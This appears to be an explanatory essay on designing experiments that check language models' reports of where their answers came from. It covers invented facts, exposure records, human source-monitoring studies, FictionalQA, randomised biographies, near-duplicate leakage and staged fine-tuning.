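# Using fictional facts and controlled exposure to test whether language models report their sources correctly

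## What a source report is and why its correct answer has to be constructed

A source report, also called a provenance self-report, is a language model's statement of where one of its answers came from. For example, after the model answers a question, the user might ask whether the answer came from the model's training, the text it was given, or its own reasoning. The source matters because a remembered answer may be out of date, and a model can still reach a wrong answer by reasoning badly from a correct document. To check whether a source report is accurate, an experimenter has to know the true source without asking the model, which is rarely possible with ordinary facts.

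Inventing the fact avoids this problem. Suppose three copies of one model are tested on the sentence "The composer Oda Brenwick grew up in Tarsholm", where both the composer and the town are fictional. The first copy gets extra training on documents that state the sentence. The second receives the sentence in the same message as the question. The third never receives the sentence, but its message says that Brenwick grew up in the same town as the painter Luc Ferrand, and that Ferrand grew up in Tarsholm. All three answer "Tarsholm" when asked where Brenwick grew up, but they should give three different replies when asked where the answer came from. The word "Tarsholm" doesn't show which reply is true of which copy, so grading the replies requires a record of what each copy was given.

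What a model keeps from training is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. The prompt is the text the model receives along with the question, and it does not change the weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and experimenters use it to put new facts into the weights. Chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. The model reads its own earlier words as it writes, so it can copy a conclusion from its chain of thought just as it can copy text from the prompt.

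An exposure route is the way a fact reaches the model. The fact can be stated in training, stated in the prompt, or implied by premises. Recall means using the weights to produce a fact that was stated in training. In inference, the model combines stated premises to produce a fact that no text stated. The premises about Brenwick and Ferrand could both be in the prompt, both in the fine-tuning documents, or one in each, so a full label for an inferred answer has to include where the premises were as well as the fact that the model combined them. The exposure record is the experimenter's log of what each copy of the model read, where, and how often.

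### Available and used

A source report is a model's claim about what produced its answer. The exposure record lists only what was available to the model, so with real facts, marking the report against the record can give the wrong result even when the record is perfect.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, asked four models questions such as "What is the capital of France?" with a one-sentence document in the prompt. When the document stated that the capital of France is Paris, the models answered "Paris" and reported the document as their source. When it stated that the capital of Canada is Ottawa, they again answered "Paris" but reported their own knowledge as the source. The researchers had already checked that each model could answer such questions with filler text in place of the document. The answer was therefore overdetermined when the document supported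 it, because the model had two sources and either alone would have produced "Paris". In that case, "the document" may be a true report of what happened inside the model, or it may only reflect the presence of a document containing the answer. The record of what the model was exposed to is consistent with both.

Afendulev and colleagues wanted to know which internal state the model's report depends on. They leave undecided whether that state encodes the availability of evidence, the model's use of it, or both. They kept only the runs in which the model's unedited report matched the label they expected. This suits a study of mechanism, but it means that their success rates don't measure how accurate the model's reports are.

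The same difficulty arises in systems that fetch documents and paste them into the prompt, because the fetched documents often overlap with the training data. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) names this problem. If reading the document and recalling from the weights would yield equally plausible text, nobody can tell from the output alone which one produced the answer. The paper also distinguishes this from the older problem of membership inference, which is working out whether a given text was in the training data. Even a complete list of the training data would not show whether that text drove a particular answer.

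One way out is to make the sources disagree. Afendulev and colleagues also used documents stating that the capital of France is Tokyo, and a model that answers "Tokyo" has hardly done so from memory. This works, but the model now has to go along with a falsehood that its weights contradict, so its willingness to follow the document becomes part of what the experiment tests. (The researchers had to instruct the models to prefer the document.)

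An invented fact avoids this problem. The copy with the Brenwick sentence in its prompt has nothing about Brenwick in its weights. If it answers "Tarsholm", the answer came from the prompt, barring a very lucky guess. The model used the only source it had, so the exposure record can serve as an answer key.

### Source monitoring in people

Psychologists ran into the same scoring problem decades earlier. They call working out where a memory or belief came from source monitoring. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that later studies build on. In this framework, people judge a memory's origin from what the memory is like, because it has no label naming its source. According to the research thesaurus Loterre, people attribute a memory to perception if it has more perceptual, spatial, temporal and emotional detail, and to imagination if it has more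 traces of their own thinking. A source report can therefore be wrong because the memory is poor, or because the person draws a bad conclusion from a good memory. It can also be right for bad reasons, as when someone correctly guesses the source from how odd the fact is.

*Retrieval without Recollection* (Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan, 1984) describes an early experiment with invented facts. Two experimenters read out fictional statements such as "Bob Hope's father was a fireman," so people who later answered correctly could have learned the answer only from one of the experimenters. But if every test question had concerned a fiction, people could have named an experimenter each time without remembering anything. The test therefore included questions such as what Al Capone did, which people would have learned at school or from a newspaper. A second experiment, with 24 students, added questions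 about fictional characteristics that nobody had read out, so that a strange question no longer implied that an experimenter had supplied the answer. Experimenters who ask a model about an invented person such as Oda Brenwick need the same precaution, because a name that sounds made up is itself a clue to the source.

The experimenters also had to control for guessing, because someone could guess a job like "fireman" by chance. When one of the eight patients with memory disorders in the first experiment guessed an answer before hearing it, the experimenters told the patient it was wrong and taught a backup answer instead. This happened 8 of the 256 times a question was first asked, or about 3%.

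On nearly 40% of the trials on which the patients recalled an invented fact, they failed to recollect that either experimenter had told them. In 70% of those cases they claimed to have guessed the fact or to have "deduced" it from what they knew about the person. The researchers could recognise this as recall reported as inference only because they had made up the facts. Patients who named an experimenter seemed to favour whoever was asking the question. They were right 74% of the time when the same person had supplied the fact and 42% when the other had. This bias would have passed for accuracy if Schacter and colleagues had not balanced the two cases. The students recalled 55% of the facts after twenty minutes and 31% after a week. They often confused the two experimenters, but rarely failed to recollect that one of them was the source.

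Giving only one informative source per question makes the correct answer certain, but a correct answer may not show an understanding of where the knowledge came from. Haigh and Robinson (2007), in *What Children Know About the Source of their Knowledge*, pointed out this problem in studies of young children. A child who has only looked at a toy can answer "I saw it" by describing what just happened, without understanding that looking is how she knows. So they gave children aged three to five two experiences on every trial, only one of which was informative. In one version, the child looked at a toy hidden in a tunnel when the two possible toys differed only in hardness, and the experimenter then felt the toy and said which one it was. The children could often report the available sources without identifying the one they had used. On trials like this, where they learned the answer by being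 told, they correctly said who had looked and who had felt an average of 1.00 times out of 2, but correctly said how they knew only 0.51 times. In a second experiment, children scored 3.07 out of 4 on who had said the right thing and what the well-informed player had said, but 1.63 on how they knew.

When the experimenter said he might not have felt the toy properly, children who had relied on him tended to accept that it could be the other toy after all. Those who had failed the "How do you know?" question were no less likely to accept this than the others. Evidently, undermining a source can reveal that someone relied on it, even if their verbal report is wrong.

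Suppose one copy of a model has a sentence in its prompt, as part of a document, and another copy is fine-tuned on that sentence. If only the first copy has a document in its prompt, then "from the document" will be correct whenever the prompt contains one, even if the model can't tell where the sentence came from. Giving the fine-tuned copy a document about something else removes this shortcut without changing the correct answers.

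### Taught facts and worked-out facts

*Eight-Year-Olds’ Attributions of the Origins of Self-Generated Knowledge* (Dugan, 2016), a master's thesis at Emory University, set out to compare facts that people had heard with facts they had inferred, which was not the aim of any of these experiments. It used a method that *We Know More Than We Ever Learned* (Bauer, 2021) describes at length. People learn two related facts in separate episodes and are then asked a question that can be answered only by combining them.

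Seventeen eight-year-olds listened to four pairs of short illustrated stories. In two of the pairs, each story taught one of two related facts, for example that palm tree leaves are called fronds and that palm tree leaves are used to make baskets. A child could combine these to infer that fronds are used to make baskets, which neither story stated. In the other two pairs, the second story stated the conclusion. After each pair, the experimenter asked a question such as "What are fronds used to make?" and gave no feedback. A week later the children heard the questions again, and after each correct answer they chose where they had learned the fact. The choices were the first story, the second story, "I figured it out myself," "I've always known that," and "I don't know."

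The thesis reports averages per child. Multiplied out, they give these counts:

| | Conclusion taught | Conclusion left to the child |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first session (of 34) | 33 | 31 |
| Correct a week later, unprompted (of 34) | 28 | 23 |
| Source given: second story | 17 | 14 |
| Source given: first story | 3 | 1 |
| Source given: any of the other three choices | 8 | 8 |

No child ever chose "I figured it out myself."

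Dugan grouped the two stories as external sources and the other three choices as internal ones. Children chose external sources significantly more often for taught facts (p = 0.041) but not for worked-out facts (p = 0.187), and the thesis concludes that children are uncertain where their self-generated knowledge comes from. The counts suggest that their answers differed little between the two conditions. Children named a story for 20 of 28 taught facts (71%) and 15 of 23 worked-out facts (65%), and they named the second story for 61% of the facts in both conditions. In this sample, the answer "the second story" would not have helped anyone tell whether a child had been taught a fact or had inferred it, though with so few children a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

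Dugan's explanation for the second story's popularity is that a child could first have combined the two premises then. A habit of naming the later story doesn't explain all the answers, since 11 of the 18 story choices for the first premise of the worked-out pairs correctly went to the first story. One boy described putting the two facts about palm leaves together and then credited the whole to the second story. *Self-derivation through memory integration* (Bauer, Esposito and Daly, 2020) likewise found that children remembered details of the episodes behind knowledge they had derived. If Dugan's explanation is right, "the second story" is a partly correct report of an inference, because it gives the source of the last premise but leaves out the combining. Anyone writing an answer key for inferred facts has to decide beforehand whether to count such a reply as correct.

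The experiment controls for several possible problems. It used the taught and worked-out versions of each story pair equally often, so differences between topics cancel out. Children answered about equally well in both conditions, so weaker memory for one kind of fact is unlikely to distort the comparison of sources. Each story had its own main character to help children tell the sources apart. Children were asked for a source only after they had answered correctly without prompting, so none had to explain the origin of something they didn't know.

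The study leaves other questions open, mostly because it used real children and real facts. Fronds are used to make baskets, so "I've always known that" may sometimes have been true. Dugan scored "I don't know" as an internal source, although a child who says this is not claiming any source. The first session also makes it hard to tell recall from inference, because nearly every child had said "baskets" aloud by the end of it and could simply remember saying so a week later. A language model starts a new conversation without the old one, so it avoids this problem unless someone has trained it on the old conversation in between. Within a single conversation, the problem returns as soon as the model writes its conclusion into a chain of thought.

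### What an answer key has to satisfy

An exposure record can serve as the answer key only if the model did not know the fact beforehand. Studies with people can do little more than ask participants about this. *Neural substrates of knowledge integration*, which uses the same two-premise method with facts about apple seeds and cyanide, follows every fact with the question "Did you know this fact before?" The reply is itself a source report, so the check relies on the ability being tested. With a model, the experimenter can run a blind test, which is impossible with a child, by putting the question to a copy that has never been exposed to the fact and counting how often it answers correctly. Inventing the fact makes a low score likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the copy could still guess a made-up person's job if the job is an ordinary one.

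The test must leave only one route to the answer. Any other route to the answer, or to the correct source label, is leakage. With inferred facts, a single premise may be enough to suggest the conclusion. Bauer and San Souci tested for this in the 2010 experiment that introduced the story pairs. According to Dugan, six-year-olds who had heard both premises answered 67% of the open questions correctly, and on pairs where they had heard only one premise they still answered 17% correctly. If they would have got that 17% right even without the second premise, then about a quarter of their correct answers with both premises (17 out of 67) didn't require combining them. An answer key that marked "I worked it out" as the correct source for all of those answers would then be wrong. Dugan's own experiment had no one-premise condition, so that share is unknown for the eight-year-olds.

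Leakage of the label can be just as damaging. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a human source-monitoring test for models, which have to say whether they produced a word themselves or received it from outside. The models scored at ceiling on the words they had produced, because those words were still in the conversation when the question came. This score shows that a model can look back at a transcript, but it is little evidence about whether the model has any subtler access to where its answers come from.

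The model must also have used the open route. This mostly follows if the other two requirements hold and the answer is correct, but the experimenter has to check that it is correct, because a model can misread its prompt. In the same study, across 1,728 trials on which the word came from outside, the strongest predictor of a wrong source report was the model's failure to reproduce the word. One small model, Gemma3:12b, scored 47.9% in one version of the test, no better than chance. The study's statistical model predicts a score of 90.9% on trials where Gemma3:12b had read the word correctly. Without separating out those trials, a reading failure would have looked like an inability to tell sources apart. Where doubt about use remains, the experimenter can run a removal test by taking the Brenwick sentence out of the prompt and asking again to see whether the model still answers "Tarsholm".

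## Invented events taught only through training documents

Of the three copies of a model that answer "Tarsholm", the one that learned the answer in fine-tuning takes the most work to prepare. A prompt needs only one sentence about Oda Brenwick, but fine-tuning usually needs many documents, worded differently enough that the model learns the fact and not just one string of words. The experimenter must then show that a correct answer came from those documents. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset of invented events to study how models memorise facts. They never asked a model where its answers came from, but they tried hard to put facts into its training and nowhere else. How that attempt partly failed matters to anyone who wants to mark "from training" as right or wrong.

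### From seed event to question

OpenAI's GPT-4o first wrote 100 seed events, each a short paragraph about something that could have happened but didn't. The researchers supplied a year and a few random words for each seed to make the events more varied, and told GPT-4o to avoid time travel, space travel and other science fiction. GPT-4o then expanded each seed into a fact sheet listing people, organisations, places, dates, events and the reasons behind them. From each fact sheet it wrote 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, two encyclopedia entries, three corporate manuals and two blog posts. Finally, it wrote five questions, with answers, about each document. This produced 1,500 documents and 7,500 questions. For example, the answer to one question is Lila Sorvino, the entrepreneur behind some AI-driven ice cream carts.

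GPT-4o also attempted every question in two ways and graded both attempts. On the blind attempt, it saw only the question and could reply that it didn't know. On the informed attempt, it also saw the document that the question was about. If the informed attempt fails, the question may be vague, or the document may not really answer it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues dropped exact duplicates and the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly blind, which left 3,036 of the 7,500 questions.

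They recorded the informed grade but didn't filter on it, which let some doubtful questions through. In one of their training experiments, Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, went from wrong to right on 540 questions. GPT-4o had failed 43 of those even when given the document. An experiment on source reports should filter on both grades, because nobody can tell where a correct answer to a broken question came from.

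Testing a model without access to the documents can show whether it could already answer the questions. *MemGym* (2026), a test environment for the memory of AI agents, includes a task in which the agent must recall documents it read earlier. In a pilot with real people and places, models scored between 0.70 and 0.85 without any memory of the documents, because they had already learned the answers in training. The developers then replaced real names and numbers with invented ones and fixed some faults in their checking software, and the score without memory fell to 0.113. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses a weaker check. It generates invented entities with a small model and rejects any name that comes up twice, but never checks an outside source to see whether the entity exists.

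The blind test in *FictionalQA* may not catch every question that the trained models could guess. GPT-4o answered open questions in that test, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models and tested them with multiple-choice questions. A name that GPT-4o can't produce without seeing the fiction may be easy to pick from a list of four. Before it had read any of the fiction, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly on 31% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

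### Correct answers about events the model never read

Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained the models on a mix of the fictional documents and ordinary web text, with fiction making up about 5% of each batch. When they tried 50% or 100% fiction, the models seemed to memorise the documents word for word without learning anything they could use elsewhere. The training data included the documents but not the questions.

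The researchers held back part of the fiction in three ways. In the document split, they held back one document of each style for every event. In the style split, they held back all the documents of one style, such as every blog post. Neither split reliably shows whether a model was exposed to a particular fact. A model that wasn't trained on one news article about an event was still trained on ten other documents about it, any of which may state the fact. The event split avoids this problem by including all the documents about two-thirds of the events in training and none about the rest. Questions about the remaining third should then test the model on facts that weren't in its training documents.

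They didn't. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B on four-option questions in the event split:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents (1,984 questions) | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out of training (1,052 questions) | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

The model improved almost as much on events it had never read about as on events it had. The fiction caused the improvement, because a control model (the smaller Llama-3.2-1B) trained on the same web text without the fiction did not improve. But reading about a particular event added only about half a point to the gain.

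Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models learned mainly "distributionally, not atomically", picking up general patterns in the fiction more than individual facts. They also suspect that the events overlap more than they had intended. General patterns could help with questions about the left-out events, such as who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon. The options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Before training, the model ranked "tie" first. Afterwards it ranked "Thomas Bright" first, although it had read nothing about the Waterfall Whisper. Only "Thomas Bright" is a person's name, so a model could get this right just by learning that the answer to a "who" question is usually a name.

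The options are poor partly because of how the researchers built the test. They took the wrong options from the answers to other questions and had a small model choose the ones that best matched the true answer in grammatical form. "Western and Eastern" appeared in nearly a third of the lists. This repetition doesn't explain the whole result. Excluding the questions on which the model merely stopped choosing "Western and Eastern", it still learned 21.0% of the questions it had first got wrong about trained events and 19.1% of those about left-out events.

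Shared vocabulary doesn't explain much either. The researchers measured the overlap in words and names between the training material and the left-out material, and it was no greater for the questions on which the model had improved. Another result fits the idea of learned patterns better. Among the questions the model had first got wrong, it learned more of those whose answers appear word for word in the document behind the question than of those whose answers appear only in different words. The rates were 34.6% and 12.4% for trained events, and 32.0% and 12.1% for left-out events. The model never saw the documents about the left-out events, so seeing the exact words can't explain the difference there. Word-for-word answers are probably more often short names, which are easier to recognise as the right kind of answer.

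Suppose the trained model picks Thomas Bright and reports that it learned this in training. According to the exposure record, the report is false, because no training document mentioned the discovery. But training did change the model's answer, since it chose wrongly beforehand. Labels based on the record are no more reliable for events the model did read about. It got 899 of those questions right, but it would still have got about 862 right if it had scored only as well as it did on the left-out events. An experimenter who marks "I remember this from training" as correct for all 899 is mostly crediting the model with memories it may not have needed. Correcting for lucky answers would fix the total without showing which of the 899 answers were recalled.

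The blind test should therefore use a model that has trained on the same kind of fiction but not on the event in question. That model scores 43%. An untouched model scores about 31%, but it has learned neither the events nor the patterns common to the documents, so its score makes the questions look harder to guess than they are. A second training run could include the events left out of the first and leave out those the first included. Every question could then be tested on one model that trained on the event and one that did not.

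Asking open questions would also help, since a model can't infer the name "Thomas Bright" from style alone. Better multiple-choice options would help too. Kirchenbauer and colleagues have since released a second set of multiple-choice questions. A newer model wrote the wrong options while seeing the document, then attempted each question four times without the document and four times with it. None of their reported experiments uses this set.

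*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes a collection of invented future elections, disasters and sports seasons. Its developers removed 14.3% of the events generated in one stage because they were too similar to earlier ones. The collection still includes some real people, such as half the players in its 2034 World Cup.

One test in *FictionalQA* did distinguish the documents the models had trained on from those they hadn't. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave the models the beginning of a document and asked for its last 50 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). After enough repetition, the models could finish the documents they had trained on, but their success on held-back documents stayed near zero, even though those documents described the same events. Word-for-word completion is much better evidence of exposure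 than a quiz answer, but it is evidence that a model trained on a particular text, and a source report is usually about where the model learned a fact.

### Facts that a model has read but cannot produce

The quiz can also err in the other direction. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on the fact sheets instead of the documents, the models memorised most of the sheets but improved least on the questions. A list of plain facts looks like the ideal way to teach, and it was the worst of the formats they tried. (There were also far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the comparison isn't only about format.)

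*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with biographies of 10,000 invented people. Some models trained on all the biographies first and then on questions about half of the people. Others trained on the same biographies and questions mixed together. Both groups stored the biographies in their weights, but on questions about the other 5,000 people, the models with mixed training scored over 38 points higher. The models trained in two stages often failed to recall facts they had stored.

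A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model never learned the fact. If the model gets Brenwick's home town wrong and reports that it was never taught this fact, the exposure record contradicts that report, but the model may have been unable to retrieve what it learned. Dugan asked children for a source only after a correct answer, and the same rule makes sense here. It also makes sense to include practice questions about other invented people in the training, so that fewer answers are wrong and have to be excluded.

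### Rewritten passages and independent biographies

The facts about each *FictionalQA* event come from a single story, so they support each other. A model that remembers some of them might infer another instead of recalling it, even if it certainly read that fact in training. How much this matters depends on how the experimenter invents the facts.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used an earlier method, rewriting real text, in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They gave GPT-4 passages based on Wikipedia and told it to write similar ones with the named entities replaced. They inserted 120 such passages at chosen steps in the training of OLMo, an open model whose training data anyone can inspect. For each passage, they wrote 15 unfinished sentences and measured the probability the model assigned to the right ending. Five sentences came from the passage,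 five were paraphrases, and five were meant to require combining several of the passage's statements.

Rewriting gives natural prose, but real knowledge can survive it. One passage describes the fortieth government of Mars, under the statesman Zorgon. A sentence meant to test whether the model can combine facts says that this government reached a historic agreement with one of Mars's moons, which the model must name as "Deimos". Mars has only two moons, so a model that had never heard of Zorgon could guess correctly half the time. Neighbouring sentences in the passage also mention an initiative with Deimos and say that it was meant to establish ties between planets. The model could therefore reach the answer through general knowledge, recall or a small inference. This did little harm to the study by Chang and colleagues, which tracked how the answer's probability changed after each reading,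 so the model's prior knowledge largely cancelled out. The item would fail as a test of source reports, however, because a correct answer would not show which of these routes the model had used.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) drew every fact about their invented people at random, so that a model could not infer one fact from another. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: a birthplace and a current city (both from a list of 800), a university (from 200), a major (from 100), an employer (from 500) and a date of birth. The researchers removed a link between people's cities and employers that was in the dataset they started from, because it would have let a model infer where someone lived from where they worked.

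When each fact is drawn independently, knowing five facts about a person doesn't help predict the sixth. A model that knows James Frida Zhu comes from Shanghai, studied statistics in Rotterdam and works for Global Dynamics still has only a 1 in 800 chance of guessing that he lives in Cairo. Biographies of other people don't help, except by teaching the model which cities are on the list. If the model reliably answers Cairo, it must have read that he lives there.

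This design also puts a number on the kind of leak that spoiled the event split. During training, a model's loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the right answer, so a lower loss means a better prediction. A model that knows the lists but nothing about the person can do no better on average than

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{a=1}^{6} \ln N_a$$

where $N_a$ is the number of possible values for attribute $a$. With the lists above, and with birth dates drawn from any day between 1 and 31, any month, and any year from 1900 to 2100, this comes to about 6.8. A model with a lower average loss has learned something about particular people. Zucchet and colleagues saw their models reach this level early, stay there for a long time, and only then begin to learn who lived where. On the plateau, a model knows that the answer should be a large city and knows nothing else.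 Llama-3.1-8B may have been in a similar state about the Waterfall Whisper, when it had perhaps learned to expect a name. But nobody can calculate in advance how much that is worth on a quiz about stories from GPT-4o.

Zucchet and colleagues controlled for wording as well. They had 25 sentence templates for each attribute, and for each person they used 20 in training and kept five for testing. A model that does well on the test sentences can use the facts it learned in new wording.

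Random biographies are unrealistic. Some include impossible birth dates, such as 31 February, or birth years in the future, such as 2100. A person's birthplace also doesn't make any university or employer more likely. Real facts depend on each other, which is why a person asked where a friend lives may be unsure whether they were told or worked it out from the friend's job. Random biographies remove that uncertainty, so they suit tests in which "I remember it" should be the only correct report, but they can't be used to test reports of inference. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) chooses names to suit each invented person's nationality. This makes the biographies read more naturally, but it also means a model can guess a nationality from a name.

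Random biographies can also easily give away the correct source label, because they all contain the same six kinds of fact. A model might learn to report "training" whenever it is asked about a stranger's major or employer, without remembering anything. The remedy, which Schacter and colleagues used, is to add questions about people from the same generator whose biographies were not in the training data. Zucchet and colleagues found that models give confident wrong answers about such people, and that they start doing so when they start learning the training biographies. They were less confident than about people in the training data, but a model that answers with any confidence might well claim to remember the answer too, and these questions would reveal that error. Zucchet and colleagues couldn't have run this test, because most of their models had only 44 million weights and were trained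 only on biographies. It would require fine-tuning a model that can hold a conversation.

### What counts as absent from training

All these designs need some facts to be absent from the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed that whether a text counts as absent depends on how one searches for it. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half the model could produce exactly from the first. They then deleted these sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model could still complete 40% of the deleted sequences.

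They then tried stricter filters, which deleted a stretch of text if it shared even a short run of tokens with any of the sequences. The results for the model with 1.6 billion weights were as follows:

| Text deleted from the training data | Training data kept | Sequences still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
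| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69% | 1.1% |

The model still completed some sequences even after a filter removed nearly a third of the data. To find out why, Liu and colleagues searched the original data for text similar to a few of these sequences, and found closely similar text for each one.

One passage that survived the exact filter came from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Many websites quote the amendment with slight differences. One replaces a few words with an ellipsis, and another drops a comma and writes "state" in lowercase. Neither matches the deleted passage for 50 tokens in a row, so the filter keeps both. Together they contain nearly every word of the passage in the right order, and a model trained on enough of these near-duplicates learns the standard version. The model has read the Sixth Amendment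 in any ordinary sense, even though a search for the exact passage finds nothing.

Some of the other survivors come from web pages that a program filled in from a template, such as "A selection of articles related to" followed by a topic. The model learned the template in training and copies the topic from the prompt, so the completion has two sources. Most of the completions that survive the strictest filter continue a pattern, such as multiplication tables, the alphabet or a list of numbered headings. A model can continue these without having seen the particular text, so "I worked it out" might be the fairest report. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had composed a deleted passage creatively.

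They also produced the effect on purpose. They took recent texts the models had very likely not seen, such as a blog post about a quantum chip, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each by replacing tokens at random or changing the case of letters. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After brief fine-tuning on the damaged copies, models could often recite the original. For one of the texts, even a model with half a billion weights could do so when about half the tokens in each copy were random.

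Facts are harder to search for than passages because two sentences can state the same fact with hardly a word in common. A text-matching search for "Brenwick grew up in Tarsholm" would miss "Tarsholm, the composer's childhood home". Invented names make the problem manageable. Nobody outside the experiment has written about the fictional composer Oda Brenwick, so every training document that contains her name came from the experimenter, who can read them all and note which ones state or imply her home town. This works only if the name is new, so someone should check that it is.

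Near-duplicates also complicate any claim that an answer came from a particular document. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a small model, each on a random half of 1,500 questions with answers. For each item, they compared the copies trained on it with those that weren't. Training on a unique item lowered the model's loss on it by 1.41 on average. When the data also contained four versions of the item with a single token changed, training on the item itself lowered the loss by only 0.50, because the models had learned most of it from the other versions. Yet they reproduced the answers to items with near-duplicates about five times as well as the answers to unique items, by a standard measure of overlap with the true text. *FictionalQA* has 15 documents about each event, so removing one may change nothing.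 To show that an answer depends on training, the experimenter has to withhold every document about the event.

The same goes for counting how often a model has been exposed to a fact. According to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), in The Pile, a large public collection of training text, one in ten of the sequences that occur 32 times also has more than 32 near-copies. An exposure record that counted only exact repetitions would miss more than half of the copies of those sequences.

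Wei and colleagues kept a better record of what their models were trained on. They trained pairs of models from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary text, and the other on the same text with biographies, book passages and test questions inserted. The researchers first removed 7,540 documents that matched any of the texts they планned to insert, then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The model without insertions provides a blind test. The texts assigned zero appearances serve the same purpose as the left-out events, because the other model was trained on texts of the same kind but not on these. Few researchers can afford to train models from scratch, but anyone who fine-tunes a model on invented people can randomly assign how often each one appears.

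Wei and colleagues also varied when the texts appeared in training, and found that a model can forget a text that appears only early on. Chang and colleagues had already observed this forgetting step by step. The probability of the right ending jumped just after the model was trained on a passage, then fell until the passage appeared again. A model may therefore remember one fact much better than another at test time even if it saw each ten times, so the exposure record needs to show when the model last saw each one.

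## Staged fine-tuning: asking a model when it learned about an entity

*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) tests whether a model can itself report when it learned something. The researchers taught a small model about thousands of people in a known order, then trained it to say in which stage of training it had learned about each person.

### Real lives under random names

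The training data described 16,000 people from a database of historical figures, with every name replaced by a random string such as "sjdhf". In one training example, the question is when sjdhf was born and the answer is "1st century BC". Each person had six attributes (gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality), and the model trained on questions about four of them. In a second version, the aliases were phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and the wording varied much more.

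The attributes are real, so a model might recognise a person from them, just as the rewritten passage about Zorgon still contained real knowledge about Mars. This doesn't undermine the test, because working out that sjdhf is Cleopatra doesn't reveal when the model trained on sjdhf.

The researchers divided the people into non-overlapping groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, on one group after another. Each stage was five epochs, or passes through the group's examples. Most experiments had six stages.

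Training order can serve as an answer key only if nothing else distinguishes the groups. If the first group were all composers and the second all painters, a model could name the stage from a person's occupation. Assigning people to groups at random prevents this, because any differences between the groups are then due to chance and are small when each group has thousands of members. The aliases are also random, so they don't reveal the stage. Someone who read all the training examples in shuffled order could do little better than chance at identifying which of two stages an alias came from. A model that does much better must have kept some trace of the training itself.

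### From a probe to a spoken answer

Krasheninnikov and colleagues first looked for that trace in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. They gave the model questions it had not trained on, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and fitted a probe, a simple separate classifier, to the activations. They trained the probe on 80% of the aliases to tell the first group from the sixth, and it was right more than 90% of the time on the other 20%. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones.

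The probe's accuracy was the 50% expected from chance in three separate checks: when the researchers shuffled its labels, when they used a model without the fine-tuning, and when they mixed all the groups together from the start of fine-tuning. The third check is the most informative because that model had read about the same people, so a probe could still have told the groups apart if one had contained far more Romans than another.

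A probe can find information that the model can't report. The researchers therefore took a model trained on two groups of 8,000 people each and fine-tuned it on 6,400 aliases from each group to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. On the remaining 3,200 aliases, half from each group, it was right 79.8% of the time. Always answering "A" would have scored 50%.

No training text had given the stage of those 3,200 aliases, so the model must have detected something that aliases from the same stage had in common. But it learned to do this from thousands of labelled examples, much as the probe did. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether a model can ever access this information without such training. Their question would be a poor way to find out, because without that training a model has no information about which stage is "A". A fairer test might name two aliases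 and ask which one the model learned about first.

The probe's 90% comes from groups with four other stages between them, while the model's 79.8% comes from two consecutive stages, so the gap doesn't show that the model has less access to the trace than a probe has.

The model also had no way to reply that it had never seen an alias. When the researchers compared activations at different points in training, the groups of aliases fell along a line from never seen, through seen long ago, to seen recently. After the fourth stage, the group the model had trained on first was indistinguishable along this line from groups it had not yet trained on, although a different direction in the activations did separate them. A model that has learned to say "A" for older aliases might therefore also say "A" for an alias it has never seen. Adding some unused aliases and a third option, "neither", would show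 whether it does.

### Whether the signal is only confidence

A model may be more confident about people it read about recently. It could then use that confidence to report correctly when it learned about them, without any record of when the training happened. The blog post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* reports that activations in the same Llama model contain a fairly good estimate of how well the model has just predicted the current token. The post suggests that this might explain the result if the model makes smaller errors on recent data.

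Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested several explanations of this kind. They measured six properties of each activation pattern, such as its overall size, and kept a subset of aliases in which both stages had the same mix of values. Those properties can't help a probe fitted to this subset tell the stages apart. The probe did about as well as one fitted to an equally small random subset, except at two of the last ten tokens in the question. Balancing seven properties of the model's predictions, including measures of confidence, had a larger effect at the same two positions. The control closest to the blog post's suggestion was based on how well the model had predicted the earlier tokens, and it made almost no difference at most positions.

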